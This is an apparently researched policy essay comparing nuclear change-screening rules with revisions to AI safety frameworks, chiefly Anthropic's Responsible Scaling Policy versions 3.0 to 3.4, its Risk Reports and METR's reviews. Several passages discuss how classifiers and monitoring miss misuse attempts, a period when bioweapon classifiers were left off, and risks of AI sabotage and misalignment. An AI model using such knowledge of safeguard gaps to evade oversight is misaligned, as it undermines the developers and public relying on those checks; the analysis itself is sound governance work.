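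Sometimes the operator doesn't choose the loss, as when equipment has deteriorated or doesn't match its design. The operator may then introduce a temporary measure to compensate until it can make repairs, but the guidance requires it to screen that measure under 10 CFR 50.59 too. Suppose the cooling in an equipment room fails and staff prop the door open. This cools the room, but if the door was also there to keep out floodwater, the plant has a new weakness.

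Operators have more freedom to make temporary changes that support maintenance, but if they expect a change to last more than 90 days while the reactor is running, they have to treat it like a permanent one. A similar limit could help with emergency changes to an AI safeguard. A developer whose classifier had broken could switch to a stopgap without waiting for review, and would have to defend it only if it was still in use some months later.

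### Limits of the comparison with AI frameworks

A developer could adopt much of this procedure for revising its own framework. In place of the eight nuclear criteria, a screener might check whether a revision makes it more likely that a dangerous capability goes unnoticed or that a safeguard fails. Other criteria could cover the harm that would follow a failure, routes to harm that the old framework didn't consider, and changes in how the developer measures risk. An improvement on one criterion wouldn't excuse a worse result on another.

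Revision A would need an evaluation under such a scheme but might not need a review, because its deeper tests and longer interval are linked and both affect how long a dangerous capability goes unnoticed. If quarterly tests catch the capability half the time, a nuclear-style allowance of 10 per cent on the average delay would lower the detection rate that the deeper tests need from 80 per cent to about 75.5 per cent. Revision B would go to review because its risk reports don't serve the same function as the duty to halt.

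The comparison is weaker where the nuclear rule depends on a licence. The NRC examined each plant's safety case before allowing it to run, which gives some reason to think that the plant is acceptable as it stands and that departures from its design deserve scrutiny. Nobody with similar authority approved the first versions of AI safety frameworks. If a developer wrote a poor commitment in a hurry, a departure from it could easily be an improvement. Screening is still useful, but a reviewer should give the old text less deference than the NRC gives a plant's original design.

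Also, no AI regulator has the NRC's power to refuse an amendment. An AI company could set up a review body voluntarily, but it could overrule or abolish that body.

Even with a regulator, most of the nuclear system depends on operators to apply the rule honestly. *NRC May I?*, by the Southern Alliance for Clean Energy, an advocacy group concerned about a plant in Florida, reports that inspectors check less than one per cent of operators' evaluations and have still found dozens of violations in recent years. These findings don't show how common violations are, because inspectors may not choose their cases at random. There is some evidence that clear guidance helps. In NRC (1997), staff wrote that inspections had confirmed that operators' evaluations improved after the industry issued an earlier, voluntary guide.

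In one respect, outsiders can see more of what AI developers do than of what nuclear operators do. A nuclear operator doesn't have to report a change to the NRC if it passes the initial screen, and the rule requires records only of changes that went on to evaluation. Anyone can compare the published versions of an AI framework, but that won't reveal whether the developer has become worse at carrying out a commitment whose wording hasn't changed.

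The lack of a fixed safety analysis for AI is a more serious difficulty. A nuclear screener can accept an increase in a diesel generator's start time from 10 to 12 seconds, and send an increase to 13 for evaluation, because someone has already established that the plant can tolerate 12. No one has worked out how many months a dangerous AI capability can safely go unnoticed. Without such a figure, a screener can't tell whether a loosening uses up spare margin or cuts into necessary protection, and has to treat every longer interval between tests as adverse. The AI screen therefore flags more changes than the nuclear one. If developers published the assumptions behind their commitments, revisions that stayed within those assumptions could pass.

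Reactors also change slowly. If an operator maintains a plant properly and doesn't alter it, its risk stays roughly the same, so it makes sense for changes to trigger scrutiny. AI models, however, become more capable every few months, so a commitment to test every quarter may give less protection next year than it does now, even if its wording is unchanged. Screening revisions would not detect this, so it would need to be combined with a regular check on whether existing commitments are still adequate, such as the annual review that California requires.

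The scope of 10 CFR 50.59 corresponds to only part of an AI framework. The rule covers equipment, operating procedures and safety analyses. It excludes managerial procedures for training, shift staffing and safety review committees, and the industry has separate guidance for changing operators' commitments to the NRC. An AI framework's tests, classifiers and security controls resemble the things the eight criteria cover, but its publication deadlines, whistleblower channels and board approvals don't. A screener can't easily estimate how much more frequent an accident becomes when a company drops a commitment of that kind.

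## Where nuclear regulators judge a whole plan or total risk

Much of an AI safety framework consists of reports, procedures and staff duties, which 10 CFR 50.59 largely doesn't cover. Nuclear plants have similar commitments in their plans for quality assurance, security and emergencies, and the NRC has a separate test for changes to each. The NRC also lets operators who apply for a licence amendment add up the effects of several changes on a plant's total risk. In July 2026 it proposed letting them use that combined effect, within limits, to decide whether they need to apply.

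### Changes to written plans

10 CFR 50.54 sets the tests for changing written plans without the NRC's prior approval. Under paragraph (a), an operator may change its quality assurance programme if the change doesn't "reduce the commitments" that the NRC accepted. Under paragraph (p), it may change its security plans if their "safeguards effectiveness" doesn't decrease. Under paragraph (q), it may change its emergency plan if it keeps an analysis showing that the change doesn't "reduce the effectiveness of the plan", and if the new plan still meets the NRC's planning standards.

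The quality assurance test is close to the strict view of AI revisions, because an operator that drops one commitment and adds a better one has still reduced a commitment. But the regulation lists some exchanges that don't count as reductions, such as adopting a newer standard that the NRC has approved. An operator can also use an alternative that the NRC has accepted elsewhere, if the reasons for accepting it apply to its own plant. In effect, the NRC has reviewed these offsets in advance. If a change reduces a commitment, the operator can treat it as accepted after 60 days unless the NRC has responded sooner. A similar deadline would address some of the worry that reviews of AI frameworks would drag on.

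The security test concerns the effectiveness of the plan, so an operator could argue that new cameras make up for fewer patrols. The emergency test allows less offsetting, because the regulation defines a reduction in effectiveness as a loss of capability to perform "an emergency planning function". On that definition, a better system for warning the public can't make up for a weaker ability to measure a release of radiation. Two changes to the warning system could still offset each other if they left the operator just as able to warn people.

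These tests would give different results for Anthropic's July 2026 update, which narrowed access to full Risk Reports but added a duty to disclose redactions. The update would fail the quality assurance test because it reduced a commitment. It would probably fail the emergency test too, since telling the public about redactions doesn't help staff scrutinise a report. It might pass the security test if Anthropic could argue that the reporting system as a whole was no less effective, but that argument would be hard to check because effectiveness has no unit of measurement.

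### How the NRC measures total risk

The NRC measures accident risk as a frequency per reactor per year. A probabilistic risk assessment models how equipment failures, human errors and events such as fires and earthquakes could combine to cause an accident. Analysts estimate how often each sequence of events would occur and add up the results. Core damage frequency is the total for accidents that damage the reactor core. Large early release frequency is the total for accidents in which radioactive material escapes rapidly, before emergency measures such as evacuation can protect people nearby.

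The NRC uses core damage frequency as a proxy for a person's risk of eventually dying of cancer, and large early release frequency as a proxy for the risk of dying soon after an accident. The NRC's limits come from a goal that nuclear power should add no more than 0.1 per cent to the other risks the public faces.

Regulatory Guide 1.174, the NRC's *An Approach for Using Probabilistic Risk Assessment in Risk-Informed Decisions* (2018), explains how an operator can use these totals to support a request for an amendment. It doesn't cover changes that an operator makes without approval. The offsetting it allows therefore happens during NRC review, when staff can question the figures.

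| Measure, per reactor per year | Increase the NRC will consider whatever the plant's total | Increase it will consider only if the total is below the cap | Cap on the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core damage frequency | Less than 1 in a million | 1 in a million to 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Large early release frequency | Less than 1 in 10 million | 1 in 10 million to 1 in a million | 1 in 100,000 |

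The NRC wouldn't normally consider a larger increase. A change has to meet the limits for both measures, and a clear decrease in either measure satisfies the test for that measure.

The NRC staff's draft guidance would have allowed plants above the caps to make only changes that reduced risk or left it the same. Callan (1997), in *Final Regulatory Guidance on Risk-Informed Regulation*, told the commissioners that this was impractical because many changes that appeared neutral might increase risk by an extremely small amount. The staff recommended allowing very small increases and tracking their cumulative effect, which is partly why the smallest category exists.

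Callan set the threshold for "very small" at one per cent of the cap. That threshold, an increase of one in a million in core damage frequency, was also about the smallest change the models could resolve, since minor adjustments to the calculation could shift the answer by more. Someone who screens revisions to an AI safety commitment and passes any that look neutral may likewise miss small increases in risk, and has much worse measurements to work with.

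The industry objected that a cap on total risk would discourage operators from measuring all of it. An operator that studied accidents during shutdown, for example, would report a higher total than one that ignored them. A cap on an AI developer's total risk could similarly penalise the company that had looked hardest for hazards.

### Requests that combine increases and decreases

An operator may ask the NRC to approve several changes together, including some that increase risk. Regulatory Guide 1.174 calls this a combined change request. If any of the changes increases risk, the operator must estimate the effect of each change separately and address the uncertainty in each estimate. It must then judge the changes individually and together. If every change reduces risk, the operator may not need to quantify the effects.

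The changes should normally be related, for example because they affect the same system or the same kind of accident, or because they all extend the time that equipment may stay out of service. The guide doesn't rule out unrelated changes, so it is more permissive than the 10 CFR 50.59 screening rules, which require operators to evaluate unrelated changes separately.

A combined request shouldn't increase the risk from any accident sequence that already contributes significantly to total risk, even if total risk falls. It also shouldn't create a significant new sequence or make a minor one significant. These conditions make it difficult to offset one large increase with many small decreases, because the large increase would probably make its sequence significant.

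Operators also shouldn't trade an increase in risk from likelier events for a decrease in risk from unlikely ones. For example, the NRC says they shouldn't accept more risk from ruptured steam generator tubes in return for less risk from earthquakes, even if both involve the same safety function. The NRC doesn't explain the restriction in the guide, but a plausible reason is that estimates for rare events are less certain. Without the restriction, an operator could accept a well-understood increase in risk in return for a reduction that depends mainly on a model's estimates.

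A developer could do something similar by strengthening its precautions against a remote hazard while relaxing those against everyday misuse. A reviewer who followed the nuclear guidance would reject that trade even if it lowered the developer's estimate of total risk.

The NRC also has to guard against an operator undoing an improvement that was accepted as an offset. An operator that later modifies part of an approved combination must consider whether the rest is still acceptable. The earlier example of a cautious assumption about reactor power worked the same way.

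The NRC describes its numerical limits as approximate, and during a review an operator slightly above one can argue that its calculation was too cautious or left out a benefit. But an operator with authority to approve its own changes must submit a change to the NRC if the result is even slightly above a limit. This distinction makes sense for AI frameworks too, because a developer screening its own revision will be tempted to resolve every close case in its own favour.

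### Protection against accidents missing from the model

A low total risk isn't enough for approval. The operator must also show that the change is consistent with defence in depth and keeps sufficient safety margins. It must comply with existing regulations or request an exemption, and monitor the results afterwards.

Defence in depth is a separate requirement mainly because a risk assessment can include only the failures that somebody has thought of. The NRC describes four layers: a robust design that prevents trouble, systems that stop an event from damaging the core, containment of radioactive material, and emergency measures to protect the public. The operator has to consider how a change affects each layer in turn. It may use its risk assessment as evidence that the layers remain in balance, but not as the only evidence.

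A change can still weaken one defence and strengthen another. For instance, an operator that removes a protection against several components failing from the same cause can compensate by adding a different one, which is a form of like-for-like offset. The guidance aims to preserve defence in depth while letting operators achieve it in new ways.

The NRC prefers equipment to perform safety functions, so it is more cautious when an operator compensates for weaker equipment with inspections, training or other programmes. The operator must show that it doesn't rely on them excessively.

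A safety margin is the difference between what a plant can withstand and what it is likely to face. To show that enough margin remains, an operator must meet the relevant engineering standards and the limits in its accident analyses, or propose new limits that leave room for uncertainty. The operator can't argue that a pipe may run closer to its breaking point because a better pump has lowered core damage frequency.

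The NRC says it could have chosen a more lenient system that let operators abandon any measure that wasn't necessary for adequate protection and had little effect on total risk. It decided against this because of uncertainty and because new safety problems kept emerging, even in a mature industry. That reasoning applies more strongly to AI, where the technology and the methods for assessing it are much newer.

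### The 2026 proposal to screen by total risk

The NRC's July 2026 proposal, *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, would bring total risk into the decision about whether a change needs approval. A new paragraph, 10 CFR 50.59(e), would give operators another way to satisfy the criteria on the frequency of accidents and equipment malfunctions. They could show that a change increased those risks only minimally by calculating its effect on core damage and large early release frequencies. The other six criteria would still apply, and operators could still use engineering judgement instead of the calculation.

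The operator would need a risk model that fully covered the proposed change and that the NRC had already accepted in an earlier application. The change would also have to maintain defence in depth and safety margins.

The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (ACRS), an independent body that advises the NRC, described the proposed limits in a letter, *Proposed Rulemaking on Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* (2026). A change would have to add less than 5 in 10 million a year to core damage frequency and less than 5 in 100 million a year to large early release frequency, and the plant's totals would have to stay below the caps of 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000 a year, respectively. The limits on increases are half the thresholds for "very small" in Regulatory Guide 1.174, so an operator approving its own change could add less risk than one applying for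 an amendment.

The new paragraph would still not let an operator use an accident's milder consequences to offset its higher frequency. In the earlier example, a change makes an accident 15 per cent more frequent but halves its radiation dose. That change needs approval today because the frequency rises from 100 to 115 in a million. If only one such accident in 1,000 damaged the core, the rise would add 15 in a billion to core damage frequency, far below the proposed limit. Because the accident so rarely damages the core, the change could then go ahead without approval if it met the other conditions, but the lower dose would not count in its favour.

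When the NRC last revised the rule, in 1999, it didn't allow operators to use risk assessments in this way. In the transcript *737th Meeting Advisory Committee On Reactor Safeguards (ACRS)* (2026), NRC official Mike Franovich says this was partly because the methods were immature. Operators have since used the models for decades and had outside experts review them. The ACRS thinks this experience can ease concerns about the models' quality.

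The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (ACRS) supports the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's (NRC) proposed rule overall, but complains that operators would have little guidance on judging safety margins and defence in depth. The draft guide, DG-1466, explains in detail what makes a risk model acceptable and how large an increase in risk may be. On defence in depth, the passage that the ACRS quotes calls only for "documentation and justification" of how the operator has maintained it, and the wording on margins is the same. These judgements require expertise. NRC staff now check them when reviewing amendment requests, but under the new rule the operator would make them alone. The ACRS recommends that the first inspections concentrate on these judgements and that the NRC revise its guidance if necessary.

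An AI screen that combined a risk estimate with general principles could have the same weakness. A developer would have to meet a precise limit on the estimate, but could satisfy the principles with a few paragraphs of explanation.

The proposal would also relax the criterion on methods of analysis. An operator could adopt a method that gave more favourable results if the NRC had approved the operator's programme for testing such methods and the new method passed. Similarly, an outside body might approve how an AI developer validates its capability tests instead of approving each new test. That would suit AI, where tests quickly become obsolete, but somebody would need the authority to approve the validation process.

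The proposal is evidence that American regulators now trust these models more. It is weaker evidence that screening by total risk is safe, because nobody has yet used the new paragraph. The NRC also had other reasons for proposing it. A presidential order called for faster licensing, and the NRC estimates that the whole package would save the agency and the industry $1.86 billion.

The rule wasn't final by late October. Franovich said in July that the staff hoped to finish it during 2026, and the agency held three public meetings in August on a document of more than 550 pages, according to Nuclear News' *NRC shares more on reactor licensing proposed rule at virtual Q&A* (2026). In *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK’d*, gHale (2026) described a different rule, on the use of government test data, as the first major reactor change finalised under the order. In November the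 NRC narrowed the role of the ACRS to novel and safety-significant issues, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026).

### A trade between two accidents

An invented example shows how much the total can hide. Suppose a plant has a steam generator tube rupture about once in 1,000 years, and a serious fire equally often. For both types of accident, its safety systems fail to prevent core damage one time in 1,000. Each type therefore adds one in a million per year to the core damage frequency.

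The operator proposes a modification that makes tube ruptures 80 per cent more frequent but makes fires 60 per cent less likely to damage the core. Ruptures now add 8 in 10 million to core damage frequency, while fires subtract 6 in 10 million. The net change is

8 − 6 = 2 in 10 million a year.

Under the current rule, the operator probably needs approval, because the usual limit on an increase in accident frequency is 10 per cent. Under the proposed paragraph, the net increase is within the limit of 5 in 10 million. The increase from ruptures alone would exceed that limit, so the operator avoids review only because fire safety improved.

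The release limit might still send the change to the NRC. A ruptured tube can give radioactive material a route around the containment. Suppose 20 per cent of core damage accidents that begin with a rupture cause a large early release, compared with 5 per cent of those that begin with a fire. The change in large early release frequency is

(0.20 × 8) − (0.05 × 6) = 1.3 in 10 million a year,

or 13 in 100 million. The limit is 5 in 100 million, so the operator needs approval after all. Core damage frequency treats the two accidents as equivalent, although one is much more likely to harm people nearby.

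If both accidents had a 5 per cent chance of causing a release, the increase in release frequency would be only 1 in 100 million, and the change would meet both limits. Meeting them would still depend on the forecast for fires. If the modification achieved half the expected improvement, the net increase in core damage frequency would be 5 in 10 million, no longer below the limit.

Both effects are also smaller than one in a million, which Callan considered the smallest difference that models could resolve in 1997. Models have improved since then, and an error that equally affects the calculations before and after the change will cancel out. But an error in only the fire estimate wouldn't cancel, and could turn a small net increase into a larger one or into a decrease.

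The operator could get this result from one modification or several linked ones. If the present rule on linking still applied, the operator couldn't combine a change that made ruptures more frequent with an unrelated fire improvement. The cap would stop repeated increases only after many of them. A plant with a core damage frequency of 5 in 100,000 could make about 100 changes, each adding just under 5 in 10 million, before reaching the cap.

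### What a comparable figure for AI would require

An AI developer would first need to choose an event to count. Core damage works well for nuclear plants because it is definite, comes before most of the harm to the public, and can result from many different accidents. For misuse of AI, a developer might count how often someone gets substantial help with a biological weapon from one of its models. That measure wouldn't cover theft of a model or a model acting against its developer's intentions.

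The developer could keep a separate total for each hazard, as the NRC does for core damage and large early releases, and require any revision to meet the limit for each. It would then not have to decide how many cyberattacks are as bad as one biological attack.

It would then need to estimate how often each route to harm begins and how often each safeguard fails. Suppose 10 people a year make a serious attempt to get help with a weapon. The developer's classifiers miss one attempt in 10, and its slower monitoring misses one in five of those. One person in 1,000 who gets past both goes on to cause a catastrophe. If the safeguards fail independently, the expected frequency is

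10 × 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.001 = 0.0002,

or 2 in 10,000 a year. The developer can estimate the two miss rates by attacking its own safeguards. It has little evidence for the last figure, which might plausibly be anywhere between one in 100 and one in 100,000. The answer then ranges from 2 in 1,000 to 2 in a million, so the developer couldn't tell whether it was above or below a cap of the nuclear kind.

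But it might still be able to judge a revision. Suppose the developer improves its classifiers so that they miss only one attempt in 20, and cuts back its monitoring so that it misses three in 10. The new risk as a share of the old is

(0.05 × 0.3) / (0.1 × 0.2) = 0.75.

The risk falls by a quarter regardless of how many people try and how often they succeed, as long as the revision doesn't affect either number. These unknown numbers cancel because both changes affect the same route to harm. If the developer wanted to use better classifiers to offset weaker protection from a misaligned model, it would need absolute estimates for both hazards. This is another reason to limit credit to like-for-like offsets, at least until the estimates improve.

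Even a simple calculation of total risk is doubtful when attackers are involved. Unlike a fire, someone who wants a weapon may look for the weakest safeguard, try many approaches and tell others what works. The NRC's list of hazards for a typical risk assessment includes fires, floods, earthquakes and high winds, but not sabotage, and the NRC applies a separate test to changes in security plans. The misuse of AI therefore most resembles sabotage, which nuclear regulators largely handle outside their calculations of total risk.

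Commitments about how a company runs itself would be even harder to include in an estimate of total risk. The NRC acknowledges that analysts can't explicitly calculate how an organisation's performance affects a plant's risk. If an AI developer's estimate had the same gap, the developer could close its whistleblower channel without changing the estimate.

The figures would also need some outside checks. A nuclear operator follows an industry standard for risk models, has independent experts review its work and must keep the model matched to the plant as it runs. Before such standards were common, Callan noted, results could vary more from analyst to analyst than the differences between plants justified. AI developers would need an equivalent standard, and would have to update their risk models whenever they released a more capable system.

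Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report uses verbal ratings, such as "low" or "very unlikely", rather than figures of this kind. A screener can't subtract one such rating from another or compare it with a limit of 5 in 10 million. Anthropic couldn't easily supply suitable figures on request either, because the results of its work on biological risk were inconclusive.

Revision A, which replaces quarterly capability tests with deeper half-yearly ones, is among the easier revisions to measure. The NRC already uses risk assessment results to help decide which valves a plant can test less often, and an operator can support its case with results from similar plants. AI developers could likewise pool data on how often their tests miss a capability deliberately hidden in a model. That would help a screener judge the revision by the expected delay before detection, without knowing the probability of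 a catastrophe.

Revision B replaces a duty to halt deployment with risk reports. No test of the AI model can show how often the developer would have honoured that duty or how often a report would stop a release. A regulator following the nuclear approach would therefore have no accepted risk model for comparing the two, and the developer would have to justify the change at review.

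## AI framework revisions that loosened one commitment and added another

Anthropic has made real changes resembling both Revision A and Revision B, and enough time has passed to check whether some of the promised gains arrived. The company has rarely argued that a gain makes up for a loss. It has more often said that the old commitment was mistaken, or that competitors' behaviour made it unwise. A screener needs to tell these reasons apart, because the size of a gain matters only if the gain is meant to make up for the loss.

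### Fewer tests, October 2024

The change that most resembles Revision A is Anthropic's move from three-month to six-month testing intervals. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), the interval counts months of "accumulated post-training enhancements", meaning improvements to a model after its main training. A fourfold increase in effective compute, which combines computing power with the efficiency of the algorithms, also called for a new round of testing.

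Anthropic's update dropped a requirement for a sixfold buffer between tested models and the danger threshold, because Anthropic thought the science of testing was too immature to support a precise figure. The same update required testers to match the effort Anthropic expected from potential adversaries, and to estimate informally how further scaling and research would change the results. These requirements are vaguer than the commitment in Revision A to double the effort in each round.

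The compute rule limits the damage from the longer interval if progress is fast. Anthropic gives an example elsewhere in which effective compute grows ninefold a year. At that pace, a fourfold increase takes

ln 4 / ln 9 = 0.63 years,

or about seven and a half months, so the six-month limit comes first. If growth reached 81-fold a year, a fourfold increase would take less than four months, and Anthropic would be testing almost as often as before. But the compute rule is older than the revision, so it softens the loss without counting as a new gain.

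A strict screener would flag the change. A net screener would pass it if they believed Anthropic's account of its rushed tests. Under the conditional view, the improvement serves the same purpose as the lost testing rounds and depends on the time saved by not running them, but nobody outside Anthropic could tell whether testers had matched an adversary's effort. The change would therefore go to review, where Anthropic's admission that some earlier tests lacked basic techniques would support it.

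Anthropic had promised to define the tests for each of its AI Safety Levels (ASLs), which are tiers of safeguards, by the time it developed models at the level below. In March 2025, version 2.1 of its framework replaced this with a promise to reconsider all its capability thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards. Anthropic said that dangerous capabilities don't arrive in neat levels, so the old promise added needless complexity.

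This exchange is close to a like-for-like offset, since both promises require Anthropic to think ahead and both have a recognisable trigger. But the old promise required it to produce a set of tests, whereas it can meet the new one by reconsidering its thresholds and changing nothing. A strict screener would flag the exchange, and a conditional one probably would too. A net screener might count in the update's favour that it also added a threshold for models that could help state weapons programmes.

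### What version 3.0 removed and added

The February 2026 rewrite is the main real case of a developer weakening some commitments and adding others. The developer called its old policy "a public commitment not to train or deploy" dangerous models without adequate safeguards. The new policy moves many of those safeguards into recommendations for the whole industry, and the developer writes that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". The table draws on both policies and the comparison by Williams and Freund.

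| Subject | Version 2.2 | Version 3.0 | Effect on the commitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pausing | No training or deployment of dangerous models without adequate safeguards | Delay in two situations that depend on competitors | Weaker |
| Existing safeguards | ASL-3 protections | The same protections or better | About the same |
| Future security | ASL-4 standard, against theft by state-level attackers | A recommendation to the industry | Weaker |
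| Automated AI research | A safety argument once a model can do an entry-level researcher's job | A higher threshold, with no duty to make that argument | Weaker |
| Planned improvements | Broad standards for higher levels, mostly undefined | A public roadmap of specific goals | More specific, but soft |
| Reporting | Reports on capabilities and safeguards | Regular reports on overall risk, including some internal models | Stronger |
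| External review | Expert input on the company's assessments | A published review, required only in narrow cases | Stronger where it applies |
| Competitors | Safeguards may fall if a rival is careless | Significant effort to match a rival's better safeguard if the cost is comparable | Stronger |

Two of the new commitments serve the same purpose as the old pause. Anthropic must delay when it is clearly in the lead, and if its competitors have all contained the danger, it must delay until its protections match theirs. Neither duty applies if a careless rival is close behind, the situation Anthropic cited as its reason for the rewrite.

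Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic's starting point has changed. Under the old policy, the company began with strong safeguards and needed a reason to lower them. Now it begins with weaker ones and adopts stronger ones only if other companies do or if it has a clear lead. The practical difference may seem small, since the old escape clause also covered careless rivals, but when Anthropic doesn't know what its rivals are doing, the default is now to proceed rather than to keep the safeguards.

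The dropped commitment on automated AI research was close to taking effect. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic announced that its model Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the old threshold, but that confidently ruling this out was getting harder and took more subjective judgement than it would like. It published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model anyway. Two weeks later, version 3.0 removed the threshold. Karnofsky had been working on the rewrite for a year by then, so the timing is only weak evidence of a motive. Still, a screener should look harder at a commitment that is removed just before it would take effect.

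Anthropic added a category to its policy for sabotage by AI systems with access to sensitive assets, and removed radiological and nuclear weapons without explaining why in the policy. Williams and Freund suggest that Anthropic may have come to think radiological and nuclear risks were unlikely to end in catastrophe. That would be a good reason to drop them, whether or not Anthropic had added the sabotage category.

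One improvement that has received little attention is the rule for approving Anthropic's Risk Report. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve it if the company's case for going ahead depends heavily on the risk that other developers' models already pose. Otherwise, the chief executive and the responsible officer decide. The rule puts a check on the argument Anthropic is most likely to use when its own safeguards fall short.

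### How the three positions would treat the rewrite

Anthropic announced the rewrite as an update that would reinforce what had worked and increase transparency and accountability, in effect arguing that the policy had improved overall. In the policy itself, Anthropic also argues that if a careful developer pauses while its competitors continue, the world may be less safe. If that second argument is right, the pause commitment was harmful and dropping it needed no offset, but if it is wrong, better reports have to make up for a large loss.

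Under the strict view, the rewrite goes to review because it weakened at least three commitments.

It is unclear whether Anthropic's rewritten policy passes a net test. Williams and Freund, writing for the research organisation GovAI, came close to applying one, but they think the policy's overall effect depends on how Anthropic carries it out and how other companies react. Nobody could observe either in February, so anyone applying the test then could have approved the rewrite only by trusting Anthropic's forecast.

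They also say a pause would have shown that Anthropic took the danger seriously, and might have pushed governments or other companies to act. They don't expect the same effect from the substitute, a report in which Anthropic calls the risk unacceptably high and then justifies deployment.

A conditional screener could give the two delay duties some credit because they restrict the same thing as the old pause, but they don't cover the case of a careless rival, so they are too narrow to replace the pause. The Risk Reports would get no credit, for the same reason as those in Revision B. They also overlap with what the company already owes, since Williams and Freund find the content of the Risk Reports broadly consistent with the reports expected in California and under the EU Code. Publishing that content is still a gain because the public can read it.

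### A threshold that kept moving

Anthropic revised the policy four more times by July. The most important changes concern the threshold for automated AI research, because only models that cross it count as "highly capable" and can trigger the two delay duties or the mandatory external review. Raising the threshold therefore weakens all three commitments, even if their wording stays the same.

Under version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, a model crossed the threshold if it could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one year. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) replaced that pace with the one Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI. It also added a second way to cross the threshold, which is to have models that could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and engineers.

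Version 3.4 made the first route harder. Progress must now be twice as fast as Anthropic would expect without AI, and also twice the fastest pace it has sustained without AI over at least three generations of models. Suppose that record pace is 1. Other sources of progress have since dried up, so that without AI the pace would be 0.6, but AI raises it to 1.3. Under version 3.1, the ratio is

1.3 / 0.6 = 2.2,

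and Anthropic meets the test for pace. Under version 3.4 it doesn't, because 1.3 is well short of 2.

Anthropic made this change because it wants the threshold to catch the start of runaway self-improvement, and progress may continue at a steady rate if AI is only making up for a slowdown elsewhere. Anthropic is arguing that the old threshold was mistaken, and it may be correct. But the change took effect on 8 July 2026, and the August Risk Report assesses Anthropic's models as of 15 July, one week later. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that the company had already crossed the threshold by 15 July. A screen should, it seems, catch a change to a threshold that a developer may be about to cross.

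### Mixed changes in versions 3.1 to 3.4

Version 3.3, in May, made one part of the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons harder to meet and another part easier. A model used to meet the threshold if it could significantly help a capable team make a weapon far more destructive than COVID-19. Now it must be able to substitute for one of a small number of world-leading specialists, but the weapon need only be about as destructive as COVID-19.

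The new threshold no longer covers a model that speeds up an expert team's work on an extremely destructive weapon without replacing a specialist, but it now covers one that replaces a specialist for a weapon about as harmful as COVID-19. Anthropic's only stated reason for the change was to track the threat better. The net effect on safety is hard to judge because it depends on which kind of model is more likely to appear and how much harm each could do.

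The rules on reporting between Risk Reports also narrowed. Under version 3.0, if Anthropic found that an internal model posed significant risks beyond those of its public models, including weapons risks, it had 30 days to publish an analysis. By version 3.4, this requirement covered internal models only for risks from misalignment or automated research. The change may be justified because an unreleased model is less useful to someone who wants a weapon, but a thief or an insider could still misuse it.

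Version 3.2 strengthened external review. It let the trust request a public or private review of any Risk Report and gave it the power to approve the reviewers, whereas Anthropic previously only had to consult it about them. The trust also gained a right to regular briefings. Version 3.4 then allowed different reviewers to assess different sections, as long as at least one saw each section in full. This lets Anthropic use specialists, but it may mean that no single reviewer sees how the sections fit together.

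Internal review may have become slightly weaker. Version 3.0 promised feedback on each report from "separate internal reviewers". The current text promises comprehensive internal feedback but no longer says the reviewers must be separate. The change probably came in version 3.1, whose changelog mentions internal feedback.

Heavy redaction is one of the two conditions for a mandatory external review. Under the policy, employees who have read the full report are expected to object if the public version leaves out too much. The July revision narrowed the readership of unredacted reports, so fewer people can raise that objection.

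Version 3.4 also let a Risk Report describe the company's models as of a date up to 30 days before publication. Under earlier versions, a report covered all models publicly available when it was published. Anthropic said the gap would make thorough reports easier to produce. Like Revision A, this change gives up some timeliness for better work, but the policy sets no new standard of thoroughness in return.

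The three positions would sort these updates as follows.

| Version | Strict view | Net view | Conditional view |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.1 | Review, for the threshold and the internal feedback | Probably pass | Review, as nothing replaces the separate reviewers |
| 3.2 | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| 3.3 | Review | Unclear, as the threshold moved both ways | Review, unless the developer can show that the new threshold catches as much danger |
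| 3.4 | Review | Pass if the screener accepts Anthropic's reasons | Review, mainly for the threshold and readership |

The strict and conditional views agree on every version, which lends some support to the worry that the conditions rarely excuse anything. But the reviewer would ask different questions under each view. After a conditional screen of version 3.3, for example, the reviewer would already know to check whether the new threshold catches as much danger as the old one.

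### Whether the promised gains arrived

Anthropic has met its main reporting deadline so far. The first Risk Report came out in February 2026, and the second came out on 14 August, the date of SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). That was a little under six months after the policy took effect. The second report covered an unreleased model, so the promise to report on internal models had some effect. It described the company's models as of 15 July, the earliest date the new rule allows.

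According to Constantin's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), the August report also disclosed that Anthropic had left its bioweapon classifiers off for 133 million exchanges with contractors over 11 months. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the document for security specialists, notes that Anthropic hadn't noticed the gap earlier and revised its previous assessment of weapons risk for the worse.

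This complicates the comparison of the two policies. Williams and Freund had credited the rewrite with keeping Anthropic's existing safeguards. The written commitment stayed, but the gap was already open when the company wrote its February report, and nobody could have found it by reading the policy. The disclosure counts in favour of Risk Reports, which must describe noteworthy departures from the safeguards in the previous report. But the disclosure came too late to protect anyone during those 11 months.

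External review has gone further than the policy requires. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), for which Anthropic shared non-public material, concluded that the February report did not adequately support its claim that the risk from automated research was very low. In an accompanying post in May, METR (2026) said it expected the company to revise the public report. Although Karnofsky had worried that outside reviewers might be unreasonable, reviewers who always agreed with the company would add little.

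METR was more favorable about the August report. It agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low but disputed how clearly they fell short of the threshold. Anthropic could redact non-public information from METR's review, and METR could say whether it had. The review came out on 5 November, nearly 12 weeks after the report. Under the policy, a formal external reviewer should comment within 30 days of receiving the report, which may be too little time for a careful review.

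The trust's new power had less visible effect. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, observed that the trust had not requested an external review of the August report and recommended that it do so next time. METR's work made a request less necessary. The trust can use its power against the company's wishes, but this matters most when the company doesn't arrange a review itself, and the company hasn't yet failed to arrange one.

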